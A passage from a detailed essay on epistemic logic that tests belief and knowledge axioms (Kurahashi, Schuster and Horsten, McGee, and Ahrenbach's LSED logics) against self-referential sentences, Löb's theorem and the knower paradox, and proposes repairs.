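- Bλ → BBλ
- ¬Bλ → B¬Bλ
- Bλ → λ

Kurahashi shows that none of the three can be both true and believed by the agent. The third is the easiest to check. If Bλ → λ is true, then λ is true, because λ could be false only if the agent believed it. The agent can follow this argument, so if it believes Bλ → λ, it believes λ, which makes λ false. Even the assumption that at least one of the three is both true and believed therefore leads to a contradiction. Any logic that has one of the three as an axiom proves this assumption by necessitation, so a logic that contains everything the three stronger logics have in common becomes inconsistent when self-reference is allowed.

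Bjørdal (2026), in *Visibilism and Visibility Theory*, prefers KD to GL, the usual logic of provability, because he thinks provability should resemble truth as closely as possible. If we replace "provable" with "true" in Löb's theorem, we get "if it is true that A holds whenever A is true, then A is true". That condition is met by every sentence A, including false ones, so every sentence would be true. The axioms of KD still hold after the same replacement. This argument concerns what a notion of provability should be like, and it does not affect ordinary provability in arithmetic, for which Löb's theorem still holds.

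Bjørdal considers KDR but rejects it in favour of a logic he calls KDC, which adds the axiom B¬B¬φ → Bφ to KD. This axiom is implausible as a principle of belief. Zoe is undecided about whether there is a dog and is aware that she is undecided, so she believes that she doesn't believe there is no dog. The axiom then implies that she believes there is a dog.

The axiom also implies weak introspection. Suppose the agent believes both φ and ¬Bφ. With ¬φ in place of φ, the axiom implies that the agent also believes ¬φ, and so believes both φ and ¬φ. Bjørdal argues that his theory is incomplete by using a Gödel sentence it contains for its provability predicate. Applying the six-step proof above to that sentence gives a contradiction, so the theory cannot have KDC as its logic of provability.

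### Schuster and Horsten's survey

Before testing nine further principles against their base theory, Schuster and Horsten defend the base theory itself. The usual objection to distribution is that small doubts add up. Suppose you invite ten people to a party and, for each guest, you are 90% sure she will come. If you believe of each guest that she will come, distribution commits you to believing that all ten will, although the chance of that is only about 35%. Schuster and Horsten reply that they mean belief without reservation, and that being 90% sure a particular guest will come doesn't justify such a belief.

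One objection is that no one could believe all the theorems of the base theory. They reply, much as they did for the knower paradox, that each of their contradictions requires at most five uses of distribution or necessitation. They therefore treat the theory as a description of many ordinary reasoners, each of whom has worked through some finite part of it.

The table shows what happens when one adds each principle to the base, with and without the consistency axiom.

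| Principle | Plain reading | With consistency | Without consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| B(Bφ → φ) | Self-trust | Contradiction | The agent believes ⊥ |
| B(φ → Bφ) | The agent believes of each sentence that it believes it if it is true | Contradiction | The agent believes ⊥, or believes that it does |
| Bφ → BBφ | Positive introspection | Contradiction | No contradiction, but Löb's theorem |
| ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Negative introspection | Contradiction | The agent believes ⊥ |
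| B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ | Weak introspection, turned round | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| ¬B(φ ∧ ¬Bφ) | The agent never believes a Moore sentence about itself | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| BBφ → Bφ | If the agent believes that it believes φ, it does believe φ | Safe | Safe |
| B(∀n Bφ(n)) → B(∀n φ(n)) | If the agent believes that it believes every instance of a generalisation, it believes the generalisation | Safe | Safe |
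| For every sentence that Peano arithmetic proves, the agent believes it | Necessitation for arithmetic, stated as one general law | Safe | Safe |

Like Thomason, Tyler Burge assumed more than he needed. In 1978 he derived a contradiction from positive and negative introspection together, but either one is enough.

Robert Koons defended self-trust in his 1992 book *Paradoxes of Belief and Strategic Rationality*, but for subjective provability rather than justified belief. He reads Bφ as "φ is subjectively provable" and argues that every sentence of the form Bφ → φ is self-evident on this reading. Such a sentence is therefore subjectively provable, so B(Bφ → φ) holds, and Thomason's contradiction applies to subjective provability. Schuster and Horsten reply that the argument doesn't carry over to justified belief, because a justification, unlike an informal proof, doesn't guarantee that its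 conclusion is true.

The second principle in the table expresses a kind of optimism about reason. Kant held that some sciences, including pure mathematics, can answer every question that arises in them, and David Hilbert said that there is nothing in mathematics we cannot know. An agent with this optimism believes that if φ is true, it believes φ. If such an agent believed λ, it would infer both that it believes λ and that it doesn't. So it doesn't believe λ, which makes λ true. But by following this argument, it comes to believe λ. Schuster and Horsten also mention a more concrete reason for pessimism, which is Solomon Feferman and Robert Solovay's suggestion that nobody might ever find out whether a certain digit, extremely far out in a binary expansion involving π, is 0.

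In the base theory, the rule against Moore sentences is equivalent to weak introspection. The rule has strong philosophical support, and Declan Smithies (2012) treats it as non-negotiable and uses it to argue for introspection. He assumes that for every sentence, a person has justification to believe it, to disbelieve it, or to believe that she is suspending judgement about it. If she justifiably believes φ but has no justification for believing that she does, then she has justification for believing either that she does not justifiably believe φ, or that she is suspending judgement about whether she does. Smithies argues that believing either of these together with φ would be a Moore-type belief.

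He derives introspection from the Moore rule, but with self-reference the Moore rule leads to a contradiction. Schuster and Horsten conclude that such arguments cannot establish a law for all beliefs, even if they establish one for ordinary beliefs. A defender of the rule can still say that believing "it is raining, but I do not believe that it is raining" is always irrational, if she exempts sentences like λ from the rule.

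Of the principles compatible with self-reference, BBφ → Bφ is the most interesting for a theory of human belief. It rules out thinking that one believes something when one doesn't. Weak introspection rules out the opposite mistake, thinking that one doesn't believe something when one does, but it is incompatible with self-reference.

Schuster and Horsten doubt that BBφ → Bφ is true of justified belief. Suppose a mathematician has a long proof with a subtle error that neither she nor her colleagues have found, though they have all checked it several times. She is justified in believing that she has justified the theorem, but since her argument is wrong, she hasn't justified it. This is not a counterexample for plain belief, because she does believe the theorem. The principle still isn't obviously true of people, who may sincerely think they hold a conviction that they don't act on. But Smullyan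 already assumed it of his visitor, and it is at least coherent.

The last two principles in the table are jointly consistent with the base. Schuster and Horsten hesitate to count them among the basic laws of belief because they commit the agent to a good deal of additional arithmetic.

### Believing at every level

The second-to-last principle in the table has a simpler relative, which one might call the *quantifier principle*:

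∀n Bφ(n) → B(∀n φ(n))

Under the quantifier principle, an agent that believes φ of each number separately also believes that φ holds of all numbers. The principle in the table requires more, since the agent must also *believe* that it believes every instance. The difference matters for an agent that is good at arithmetic. It might be able to confirm that any given even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it believed this of each such number, the quantifier principle would make it believe Goldbach's conjecture, that all such numbers are sums of two primes.

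Vann McGee's *How truthlike can a predicate be?* (1985) shows the problem with adding the quantifier principle to principles like those of KD. McGee's argument is about truth, but it also works for belief. Say that the agent believes a sentence at level 1 if it believes the sentence, at level 2 if it believes that it believes the sentence, and so on. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence σ that means "there is some level at which the agent does not believe this sentence".

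1. Suppose σ is false. Then the agent believes σ at every level.
2. So for each n, the agent believes "I believe σ at level n", since this is belief at level n+1.
3. By the quantifier principle, the agent believes "I believe σ at every level", which is equivalent to ¬σ.
4. The agent also believes σ, at level 1. The consistency axiom forbids this, so σ is true.

The logic has now proved σ, so by necessitation, for each level n, it also proves that the agent believes σ at level n. But σ means that there is a level at which the agent does not believe σ. The logic therefore proves that such a level exists, while also proving of each particular level that it is not one.

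No finite number of these theorems contradict each other. A contradiction would require going through all the infinitely many levels, and every proof is finite. Logicians call such a theory *ω-inconsistent*. It is consistent, but it cannot be true of the ordinary numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, because none of them is the level that σ requires.

Stern (2017) derives McGee's theorem from Löb's in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*. The connection is easiest to see if we treat belief at every level as its own kind of belief. With the quantifier principle, an agent that believes φ at every level also believes that it believes φ at every level. Generalising over levels thus brings back positive introspection, which KD was supposed to avoid.

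The quantifier principle holds automatically in models built from worlds and arrows if every world contains the same ordinary numbers. If the agent believes φ(n) for each n, then every φ(n) is true at every world the arrows reach, so "φ holds of all numbers" is true at those worlds too. No serial frame of this kind can therefore accommodate σ. On the endless chain, for example, σ would be true at a world exactly when it was false at some later world. If σ were false at some world, it would have to be true at every later world, but each of those would need a still later world where σ was false. If σ were true at every world, there would be no later world where it was false, so it could not be true.

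Rosser-provability avoids the problem because it doesn't satisfy the quantifier principle. For each number, arithmetic proves that the number does not encode a proof of 0=1, but it doesn't prove the general statement that no number does.

Bjørdal uses a different remedy for visibility, which has the role of truth in his theory. He keeps the quantifier principle as an axiom but, citing McGee's paradox, does not apply necessitation to it. The theory still proves σ, but it can no longer go on to prove σ at each level.

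Rejecting the quantifier principle does little harm to a model of human belief, since nobody believes infinitely many separate sentences about numbers. It is a bigger problem for logicians who model belief with possible worlds. If a KD agent can do arithmetic and generalise about its own beliefs, its beliefs can be consistent, but no frame with the standard natural numbers at every world can represent them.

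## Ahrenbach's two Löb-safe logics

Ahrenbach also reduces belief to KD, but he wants one logic for knowledge and belief together. His agent should have four properties: its knowledge is true, it doesn't always know whether it knows something, it never believes contradictions, and it has strong evidence for its beliefs. Familiar axioms are enough for the first three. He proposes a new axiom for the fourth, in two versions that each give a logic.

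### The axioms

Both logics contain the following:

| Axiom or rule | Form |
|---|---|
| Distribution | K(φ→ψ) → (Kφ→Kψ), and the same for B |
| Truth axiom | Kφ → φ |
| Consistency axiom | Bφ → ¬B¬φ |
| Knowledge implies belief | Kφ → Bφ |
| Necessitation | From a proof of φ, infer Kφ |

Necessitation for belief follows from the last two rows, since the agent believes whatever it knows.

The first logic, LSED-R, adds an axiom called *Reasonable Belief*:

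Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ

Taken literally, this means that an agent that believes φ does not believe that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach reads ¬B¬ more positively, as "there is some reason to believe", so the agent believes φ only if, from its own point of view, it has some reason to think it knows φ.

The second logic, LSED-S, has *Supported Belief* instead:

Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ

An agent that believes φ does not know that it doesn't know φ. On Ahrenbach's reading, the agent believes φ only if some of its evidence supports the claim that it knows φ.

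Reasonable Belief implies Supported Belief, because an agent that knows it doesn't know φ also believes it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach therefore calls Supported Belief the weaker axiom. Every theorem of LSED-S is then also a theorem of LSED-R, so he only has to show that LSED-R is safe.

Neither logic has an introspection axiom. Ahrenbach makes sure that no operator's arrows are both serial and transitive, since Löb's theorem needs transitive arrows and the contradiction needs serial ones.

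### One world where every belief is knowledge

A frame for these logics has two sets of arrows, one for knowledge and one for belief. As before, the truth axiom gives every world a knowledge arrow to itself, and the consistency axiom gives it at least one outgoing belief arrow. Because knowledge implies belief, every belief arrow is also a knowledge arrow.

Reasonable Belief adds a less familiar condition. Every world x must have a belief arrow to some world z whose knowledge arrows lead only to worlds that x's belief arrows also reach. So in at least one world compatible with the agent's beliefs at x, the agent knows everything it believes at x. The condition for Supported Belief is the same, except that the arrow from x to z is a knowledge arrow.

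Zoe's three worlds from the beginning can illustrate this if we redraw the arrows:

| World | Belief arrows lead to | Knowledge arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no hen, no dog | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2: a hen and a dog | 2 | 2 |
| 3: a hen, no dog | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

At world 1, Zoe believes that there is a hen. World 2 is compatible with her beliefs, and there she knows that there is a hen, so her belief is reasonable in Ahrenbach's sense. World 3 is also compatible with her beliefs, but there she doesn't believe that there is a hen, because she considers world 1 possible. So at world 1 she believes that there is a hen without believing that she believes it, which means that positive introspection for belief fails.

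Ahrenbach gives a countermodel to positive introspection for belief and concludes that LSED-R is Löb-safe. His definition requires that for every operator, either one of the Löb Conditions fails or the arrows are not serial, so strictly he should also have checked knowledge. Zoe's frame shows that positive introspection fails for knowledge too. At world 3 she knows that there is no dog, but at world 1, which she considers possible from world 3, she doesn't know this. So at world 3 she doesn't know that she knows it.

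His second countermodel, to Löb's theorem itself, is the drawing with two worlds that KD45 could equally well use.

Ahrenbach also claims that his logics are complete, meaning that they prove every formula that holds on all their frames. He relies on Henrik Sahlqvist's 1975 theorem about axioms of a certain grammatical form. Each such axiom has a matching condition on the arrows that can be calculated, and a logic with these axioms proves exactly the formulas that hold on all frames meeting the conditions. Both new axioms have the right form, so the claim is correct for the plain language, in which no sentence refers to itself.

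Ahrenbach's formulas for the frame conditions are also correct, but his explanation of them in words is wrong because it leaves out the "some". He describes the condition for Reasonable Belief as if, whenever a belief arrow is followed by a knowledge arrow, a single belief arrow must lead from the first world to the last. Zoe's frame doesn't meet that condition, because a belief arrow leads from world 1 to world 3 and a knowledge arrow leads back, but no belief arrow leads from world 1 to itself. That condition corresponds to a stronger axiom, which Ahrenbach rejects. His description of the condition for Supported Belief has the same mistake and would fit the axiom Bφ → KKφ, under which every belief is knowledge.

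### Overconfident Belief

The stronger axiom is Bφ → BKφ, which Ahrenbach calls *Overconfident Belief*. An agent that satisfies it believes, of everything it believes, that it knows it. Stalnaker's logic contains this axiom. Ahrenbach rejects it because it implies positive introspection:

1. Bφ → BKφ. This is Overconfident Belief.
2. B(Kφ → Bφ), by necessitation, since knowledge implies belief.
3. BKφ → BBφ, by distribution from step 2.
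4. Bφ → BBφ, from steps 1 and 3.

If knowledge also has negative introspection, as in S5, the axiom turns every belief into knowledge:

1. ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ, by negative introspection.
2. K¬Kφ → B¬Kφ, since knowledge implies belief.
3. B¬Kφ → ¬BKφ, by the consistency axiom.
4. ¬BKφ → ¬Bφ. This is Overconfident Belief turned round.

Chaining the four steps gives ¬Kφ → ¬Bφ, so the agent believes only what it knows. Ahrenbach's knowledge lacks negative introspection, so only the first derivation matters for him. His second reason is that a realistic rational agent should be too modest to think that all its beliefs are knowledge.

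Ahrenbach had accepted the axiom in earlier work. *Reasoning About Safety-Critical Information Flow Between Pilot and Computer* (Ahrenbach 2018) describes a logic that would let a flight computer infer from a pilot's actions what the pilot has failed to notice. Belief in that logic obeys KD45 and Overconfident Belief, so it would crash by his later definition. The paper's frame conditions include the rule he later stated in words for Reasonable Belief.

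One of the cases is Copa Airlines flight 201, which left Panama City for Cali in June 1992. Because of faulty wiring, the captain's attitude indicator, which shows how the aircraft is tilted, made him wrongly think the plane was banking left. Although a backup indicator was working correctly, he rolled the plane 80 degrees to the right, and it went into a steep dive and crashed, killing everyone on board.

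Let φ be "the backup indicator shows a left bank". Ahrenbach assumes that a pilot acts only if he believes the action is safe, and infers from this that the captain believed φ. Since φ was false, the captain didn't know φ. By Overconfident Belief, he believed that he knew φ. By the consistency axiom, he therefore didn't believe that he didn't know φ, so he didn't know that he didn't know φ.

The last part of this reasoning derives Supported Belief, Bφ → ¬K¬Kφ, as a theorem. But in the earlier paper, ¬K¬Kφ, the captain's failure to know that he doesn't know φ, is the dangerous condition that a cockpit should prevent. In the later one, the same formula is supposed to mean that the agent has evidence. The captain's faulty instrument did give him some evidence, but the derivation doesn't depend on it.

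### Does ¬K¬K mean support?

Sven Rosenkranz gives a similar but more developed account in epistemology than Ahrenbach's reading. His book *Justification as Ignorance* (2021) analyses justification in terms of knowledge. As Smith explains in *Review of Justification as Ignorance by Sven Rosenkranz*, a person has justification for φ on this account exactly when she is in no position to know that she is in no position to know φ. If K means "is in a position to know", this condition is ¬K¬Kφ. Supported Belief then requires the agent to believe only what it has justification for.

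Rosenkranz defines justification for φ as ¬K¬Kφ, so a person can have it without believing φ, whereas Ahrenbach makes the formula only a necessary condition on belief. Their concepts of knowledge also differ, since distribution holds for Ahrenbach's K but not in general for Rosenkranz's. Rosenkranz holds that a person is always in a position to know whether she has justification for something, but in LSED she may not be. At world 1 of the frame above, Zoe has what Ahrenbach calls support for there being a hen, because she doesn't know that she doesn't know there is one. But at world 3 she does know that she doesn't know this, so at world 1 she can't know that she has support.

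Dutant, in *Justification as ignorance and epistemic Geach principles*, argues that ¬K¬Kφ is not enough for justification. Suppose someone asks you for the first name of the actor who played François Truffaut's alter ego. You feel that the name is on the tip of your tongue, and the feeling persists however long you think, but no name is stored in your memory. You cannot rule out that you know it is Jean-Pierre, or that you know it is something else. By Rosenkranz's definition, you then have justification for believing that the name is Jean-Pierre and also for believing that it isn't, although you actually have justification for neither.

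The case doesn't refute Supported Belief, because you hold neither belief, but it counts against Ahrenbach's reading of the axiom. An agent can fail to know that it doesn't know something for reasons unrelated to evidence. Dutant notes that even a rock is in no position to know that it doesn't know something. Rosenkranz excludes such cases by considering only subjects who have the necessary concepts, but the person with the name on the tip of her tongue has all of them. So the axiom doesn't guarantee the fourth property on Ahrenbach's list, strong evidence for one's beliefs.

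If an agent believes something, Reasonable Belief requires the agent to know it in at least one of the worlds the belief arrows reach, and Overconfident Belief requires the agent to know it in all of them. Ahrenbach describes this as a difference in how strong the agent's evidence must be, but neither axiom measures strength. Smith observes that analyses of justification in terms of knowledge often struggle with degrees of justification, because knowledge is usually all or nothing. Rosenkranz brings in probabilities to account for degrees, but Smith doubts that this solves the problem.

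### The two axioms are equivalent

Supported Belief is not weaker than Reasonable Belief. Given the other axioms, each implies the other. To derive Reasonable Belief from Supported Belief, suppose that Reasonable Belief fails for some φ:

1. Bφ and B¬Kφ. This is the supposition.
2. B(φ ∧ ¬Kφ), by necessitation and distribution for belief.
3. ¬K¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ), by Supported Belief.
4. K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ) → (Kφ ∧ K¬Kφ), by necessitation and distribution for knowledge.
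5. K¬Kφ → ¬Kφ, by the truth axiom.
6. ¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ), since by steps 4 and 5 the agent would otherwise both know φ and not know it.
7. K¬K(φ ∧ ¬Kφ), by necessitation on step 6, which doesn't depend on the supposition.

Steps 3 and 7 contradict each other, so an agent that believes φ never believes that it doesn't know φ. That is Reasonable Belief.

Suppose Zoe believes that there is a hen and believes that she doesn't know there is one. Then she believes the sentence "There is a hen, but I don't know that there is." Nobody can know a sentence of this form, because knowing the first half would make the second half false. Zoe can work this out, so she knows that she doesn't know the sentence. By Supported Belief, she therefore cannot believe it.

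The frames give a shorter proof. Supported Belief requires a knowledge arrow from x to some world z such that x's belief arrows reach every world that z's knowledge arrows reach. By the truth axiom, z is one of those worlds, so a belief arrow leads from x to z, as Reasonable Belief requires. The two logics have the same frames and, by Ahrenbach's completeness result, the same theorems, so they are a single logic, LSED.

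The consistency axiom is redundant in it, because Reasonable Belief implies consistency just as weak introspection does.

### Both operators fail

No published reply to Ahrenbach seems to mention this equivalence, or that LSED becomes inconsistent when one adds self-referential sentences. Both results follow from his axioms. For knowledge, the proof of inconsistency is the familiar knower paradox. Besides the Gödel sentence, it requires only the truth axiom and necessitation for K, and LSED has both. It doesn't require positive introspection, which knowledge in LSED lacks.

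The contradiction about belief comes from the new axiom:

1. Kφ → Bφ. Knowledge implies belief.
2. ¬Bφ → ¬Kφ. This is step 1 turned round.
3. B¬Bφ → B¬Kφ, by necessitation and distribution from step 2.
4. Bφ → ¬B¬Kφ. This is Reasonable Belief.
5. Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ, from steps 3 and 4.

Step 5 is weak introspection, which yields a contradiction when combined with a Gödel sentence for belief. Ahrenbach removed positive introspection but added an axiom that restores the part of it that leads to this contradiction. The derivation doesn't use the truth axiom, so fixing the logic of knowledge would not fix the logic of belief.

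Weak introspection also explains a remark that Ahrenbach makes without proof. He leaves out negative introspection for belief because, he writes, it would let him derive positive introspection. In KD that is not so, since KD with negative introspection has frames that are not transitive. But in LSED it is:

1. Bφ → ¬B¬Bφ, by weak introspection.
2. ¬B¬Bφ → B¬B¬Bφ, by negative introspection.
3. B¬B¬Bφ → BBφ, by necessitation and distribution from negative introspection turned round.

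This proof derives positive introspection as in S5, but with weak introspection in place of the truth axiom. So Ahrenbach's remark is correct, but only because LSED already contains a principle that a reflective agent cannot have.

Ahrenbach offers Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ as a possible compromise for readers who miss positive introspection for knowledge, meaning that if the agent knows φ, then for all it knows, it knows φ. He finds this intuitive and adds that it "does not allow Löb's theorem to destroy the integrity of knowledge". He also notes that it is the contrapositive of an instance of the truth axiom. But it is weak introspection for knowledge, and together with the Gödel sentence λ ↔ ¬Kλ it leads to a contradiction even without the truth axiom, just as weak introspection for belief does with λ ↔ ¬Bλ.

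Ahrenbach's case against the standard logics therefore applies to his own. If a logic of human belief doesn't need self-referential sentences, KD45 was already safe, and so were S4, S5 and the Kraus–Lehmann system. If it does need them, LSED is contradictory too, so it proves every formula, including positive introspection and Löb's theorem, and isn't even Löb-safe by his definition. One may still prefer LSED to KD45 because it doesn't imply that people are aware of all their beliefs, but that reason is psychological and unrelated to Löb's theorem.

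### Three repairs

The simplest repair is to drop Reasonable Belief. Belief then obeys KD, and the derivation of weak introspection no longer works, but the knower paradox is unaffected because it concerns only knowledge. Reasonable Belief is also Ahrenbach's one addition to the familiar axioms, and without it Kφ → Bφ is the only link between knowledge and belief.

One can instead limit the truth axiom to plain sentences, those without self-reference. This blocks the knower paradox, because Kλ → λ is no longer an axiom, but Reasonable Belief still produces the contradiction about belief. Returning to Supported Belief doesn't help. It is no longer equivalent to Reasonable Belief for every sentence, since the proof of their equivalence used the truth axiom, but together with Kφ → Bφ it implies Kφ → ¬K¬Kφ, the fatal compromise. So one has to limit both the truth axiom and Reasonable Belief.

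If the truth axiom and Reasonable Belief are limited to plain sentences, no contradiction follows. To show this, we can replace Zoe's three worlds with routes. A route is a list of worlds in which a knowledge arrow leads from each world to the next, such as 1, 3, 1. Arrows lead from each route only to routes that add one step to it, and they are belief arrows or knowledge arrows according to the step added. The last world on a route determines which plain sentences are true there, so the truth axiom and Reasonable Belief still hold for all plain sentences. But no series of arrows leads back to where it started. The truth of a self-referential sentence on a route therefore depends only on longer routes, and we can assign truth values by working backwards, as on the endless chain. Distribution, necessitation, consistency and Kφ → Bφ hold for every sentence, self-referential or not.

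Neither this proof nor the one for the endless chain covers an agent that does arithmetic and generalises about its beliefs. Des Rivières and Levesque's result for knowledge predicates suggests that a similar restriction would work for such an agent.

This repair gives up the first property on Ahrenbach's list, that knowledge is true. The reason is again the sentence λ, where λ ↔ ¬Kλ. If λ were true at every world, the agent would know it at every world, which would make it false. So every model of the repaired logic that contains λ has a world where the agent knows λ even though λ is false.

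The third repair is to limit necessitation, as Solovay's logic does. The truth axiom and Reasonable Belief then hold for all sentences, but necessitation doesn't apply to them or to anything proved with their help. This blocks the last step of the knower paradox. Exempting the truth axiom alone isn't enough, because the derivation of the contradiction about belief applies necessitation to a consequence of Reasonable Belief.

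This version is consistent even for an agent that does arithmetic, provided that arithmetic proves only true sentences. Read both K and B as the kind of Rosser-provability that satisfies KD. Arithmetic proves distribution and consistency on this reading, and Kφ → Bφ is trivial, so necessitation can apply to all three. The truth axiom holds because whatever arithmetic proves is true. So does Reasonable Belief: if arithmetic proved φ and also proved that φ is not Rosser-provable, it would have proved something false. (People's knowledge and belief are of course not the same thing. The reading only has to make all the axioms true at once.)

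This repair keeps more of what Ahrenbach wanted than the other two. The agent's knowledge is always true, and the agent never believes a sentence while believing that it doesn't know that sentence. But it cannot know in general that it has either property. An agent that followed the knower paradox to its fifth step would not know the conclusion, because one step rests on a principle that the agent obeys but doesn't know.

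*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes a similar approach to an agent that reasons by proofs. Such an agent can never prove that its own logic is sound. According to the post, it must still hold a "metalogical belief" that the logic is sound, or it could not confidently apply any of its conclusions. People treat the methods they rely on in the same way. But if B stands for *all* the agent's beliefs, it includes the metalogical belief. The agent then believes that each of its beliefs is true, and Schuster and Horsten's contradiction from self-trust returns. The approach works only if B stands for the beliefs the agent reaches by proof, and its trust in those proofs is counted separately. A logic of human belief would then have to leave out people's belief that their own reasoning is sound.

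### "There is a hen, but I don't know that there is"

Ahrenbach's axiom still makes sense as a principle about ordinary sentences. By distribution and necessitation, Reasonable Belief is equivalent to

¬B(φ ∧ ¬Kφ)

In LSED, an agent never believes "φ, but I do not know φ". People would find "There is a hen in my yard, but I don't know there is" as odd as the Moore sentence "There is a hen in my yard, but I don't believe there is." LSED rules out believing either one, and for plain sentences it does so without positive introspection. An agent can believe that there is a hen and have no opinion about whether it knows this, which Overconfident Belief would not allow.

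How well the Reasonable Belief axiom fits people depends on what counts as belief. Someone may well say, "I believe my keys are in the car, but I don't know that they are." If she is sincere, she believes that the keys are in the car and also believes that she doesn't know it, contrary to the axiom. The axiom is more plausible for beliefs that a person would state outright, without adding "I believe" or "I think", such as beliefs in Stalnaker's strong sense.

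Even then, the axiom requires more confidence than Ahrenbach intends. Suppose an agent believes φ₁, φ₂ and so on up to φ₁₀₀. By distribution, it also believes their conjunction. By Reasonable Belief, it then doesn't believe that it fails to know the conjunction. But knowing the conjunction requires knowing each part, so the agent can't believe that at least one of the hundred beliefs falls short of knowledge, though it may be undecided about whether they all are knowledge. Ahrenbach rejected Overconfident Belief because a modest agent wouldn't take all its beliefs to be knowledge, but most modest people go further and believe that at least one of theirs isn't.

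## Agents that do not draw every conclusion

To reach that result, the agent has to combine a hundred beliefs into one, which few people ever do. An agent that satisfies distribution and necessitation has to do much more, because it must believe every theorem of the logic and everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the proof. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, points out that even the brightest mathematician can know all the axioms of set theory without knowing everything that follows from them. Likewise, many games are worth playing only because players can see the whole position and still miss a winning strategy.

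Every contradiction so far has used necessitation, and most have used distribution too. If neither principle is true of people, a more realistic logic might also avoid these contradictions.

### Belief without distribution

Without distribution, an agent can believe φ and φ → ψ without believing ψ. We keep necessitation and replace distribution with the weaker *equivalence rule*, under which the agent believes both φ and ψ or neither if the logic proves them equivalent.

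The proof of Löb's theorem now fails at line 4, but the knower paradox is unaffected, since it never used distribution. The contradictions about belief survive as well. Take the Gödel sentence λ, with λ ↔ ¬Bλ. If the logic proves that the agent doesn't believe λ, then λ is a theorem, and by necessitation the agent believes it. If the logic proves that the agent does believe λ, then ¬λ is a theorem, so the agent believes ¬λ too, and the consistency axiom forbids that. Any principle that settles whether the agent believes λ therefore leads to a contradiction, and all the principles that caused trouble before settle it:

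| Principle | Does the agent believe λ? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Self-trust | Yes | "If I believe λ, then λ" is equivalent to λ |
| Negative introspection | Yes | Otherwise it would believe ¬Bλ, which is equivalent to λ |
| Weak introspection | No | Otherwise it would also believe ¬Bλ |
| Positive introspection | No | With the consistency axiom, it implies weak introspection |
| No Moore beliefs | No | λ ∧ ¬Bλ is equivalent to λ |

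Defining belief as ¬K¬K therefore does not avoid Löb's obstacle. Under this definition, the agent can believe of each of a hundred applicants that she will get the job. Belief so defined lacks distribution, but it obeys the equivalence rule and necessitation and rules out Moore beliefs.

There are other reasons to doubt distribution. Schuster and Horsten discuss an example from Jan Heylen about what a person is *in a position to* know. Suppose the number of books in an office is even, but nobody has counted them. You are in a position to know that the number is even, because you could count the books. You are also in a position to know that nobody knows it is even. But you can't know both at once, since counting the books would make the second claim false. Schuster and Horsten reply that this doesn't affect the beliefs a person actually holds. Even if it did, giving up distribution would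 not prevent the contradictions.

If a logic drops necessitation but keeps the equivalence rule, its agent knows no theorem at all, not even that there either is or isn't a hen in the yard. The first five steps of the knower paradox prove both λ and ¬Kλ without necessitation, so λ is a theorem the agent doesn't know. All theorems are equivalent to one another, so by the equivalence rule the agent doesn't know any of the others either. If it also knows whatever follows from any single thing it knows, then it knows nothing, because a theorem follows from everything. A workable restriction on necessitation must therefore restrict the equivalence rule too.

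### The paradox of 1960

Kaplan and Montague's original version of the knower paradox does not need necessitation as a general rule. It uses a sentence δ that means "the agent knows that this sentence is false". De Vos and colleagues set out the derivation, which in the notation used here goes as follows:

1. δ ↔ K¬δ. Arithmetic supplies this equivalence.
2. K¬δ → ¬δ. This is the truth axiom for one sentence.
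3. ¬δ, from steps 1 and 2.
4. K(K¬δ → ¬δ). The agent knows step 2.
5. K¬δ. Arithmetic derives ¬δ from step 2, and the agent knows ¬δ if it is derivable from something the agent knows.
6. δ, from steps 1 and 5. This contradicts step 3.

Step 5 is an instance of *closure*, the principle that an agent knows what follows from its knowledge. As de Vos and colleagues note, it isn't an instance of distribution, because it relies on one sentence being derivable from another, not on the agent knowing a conditional. It also uses only a single premise, so the agent never has to combine two pieces of knowledge.

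According to *Non-Classical Knowledge* (Jerzak 2017), the usual view is that we must give up one of three ideas: that knowledge is true, that we can know this, or that we can extend our knowledge by reasoning from a single premise. Jerzak keeps all three and gives up classical logic instead.

The paradox can be stated without closure, which might look like the weakest of the three because it alone assumes something about the agent's powers of reasoning. *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure* (Cross, 2001) gives such a version in answer to an argument of this kind. Replacing knowledge with a broader notion shows how this is possible. Let Dφ mean that φ is derivable in arithmetic from something the agent knows, whether or not the agent ever derives it. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ν with ν ↔ ¬Dν, "this sentence is not derivable from anything I know".

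1. Dν → ν. Whatever the agent knows is true, and what is derivable from a truth is true.
2. The agent knows step 1.
3. ν is derivable from step 1, because Dν would imply both ν and ¬ν.
4. Dν, from steps 2 and 3.
5. ν, from steps 1 and 4. But by the equivalence, ν implies ¬Dν, which contradicts step 4.

The agent only has to know one sentence here and draws no conclusions. The weak point is step 2, because knowing step 1 requires knowing both that knowledge is true and that arithmetic never leads from truth to falsehood. An agent without closure might know both facts and never combine them, though someone could simply tell it step 1.

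De Vos and colleagues mention a dispute between Cross and Gabriel Uzquiano about whether one of Cross's assumptions is acceptable. Cross also published a correction to his argument in 2012. If some version of the paradox survives without closure, the truth axiom and the agent's knowledge of it are the more likely causes.

### Truth that the agent does not know about

Alexander (2012), in *The Rule of Global Necessitation*, keeps the truth axiom but denies that the agent knows it. He divides axioms into *global* ones, which the agent fully trusts, and *local* ones, which are true but which the agent may not know. Necessitation applies only to what the global axioms alone prove. Solovay's logic has the same structure, with the axioms of GL global and the truth axiom local.

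Whether an agent knows a theorem can depend on the premises used to prove it. Let Ψ be a true sentence of arithmetic that Peano arithmetic can't prove, and consider someone who knows only what Peano arithmetic proves. Suppose we take as axioms both Ψ and the statement that she doesn't know Ψ. We can then conclude by necessitation that she knows Ψ, which is a contradiction. In 1960, John Myhill proposed limiting necessitation to purely arithmetical sentences, but this doesn't prevent the contradiction, because Ψ is arithmetical. The mistake is to assume that she can establish Ψ by a proof whose premises she doesn't know.

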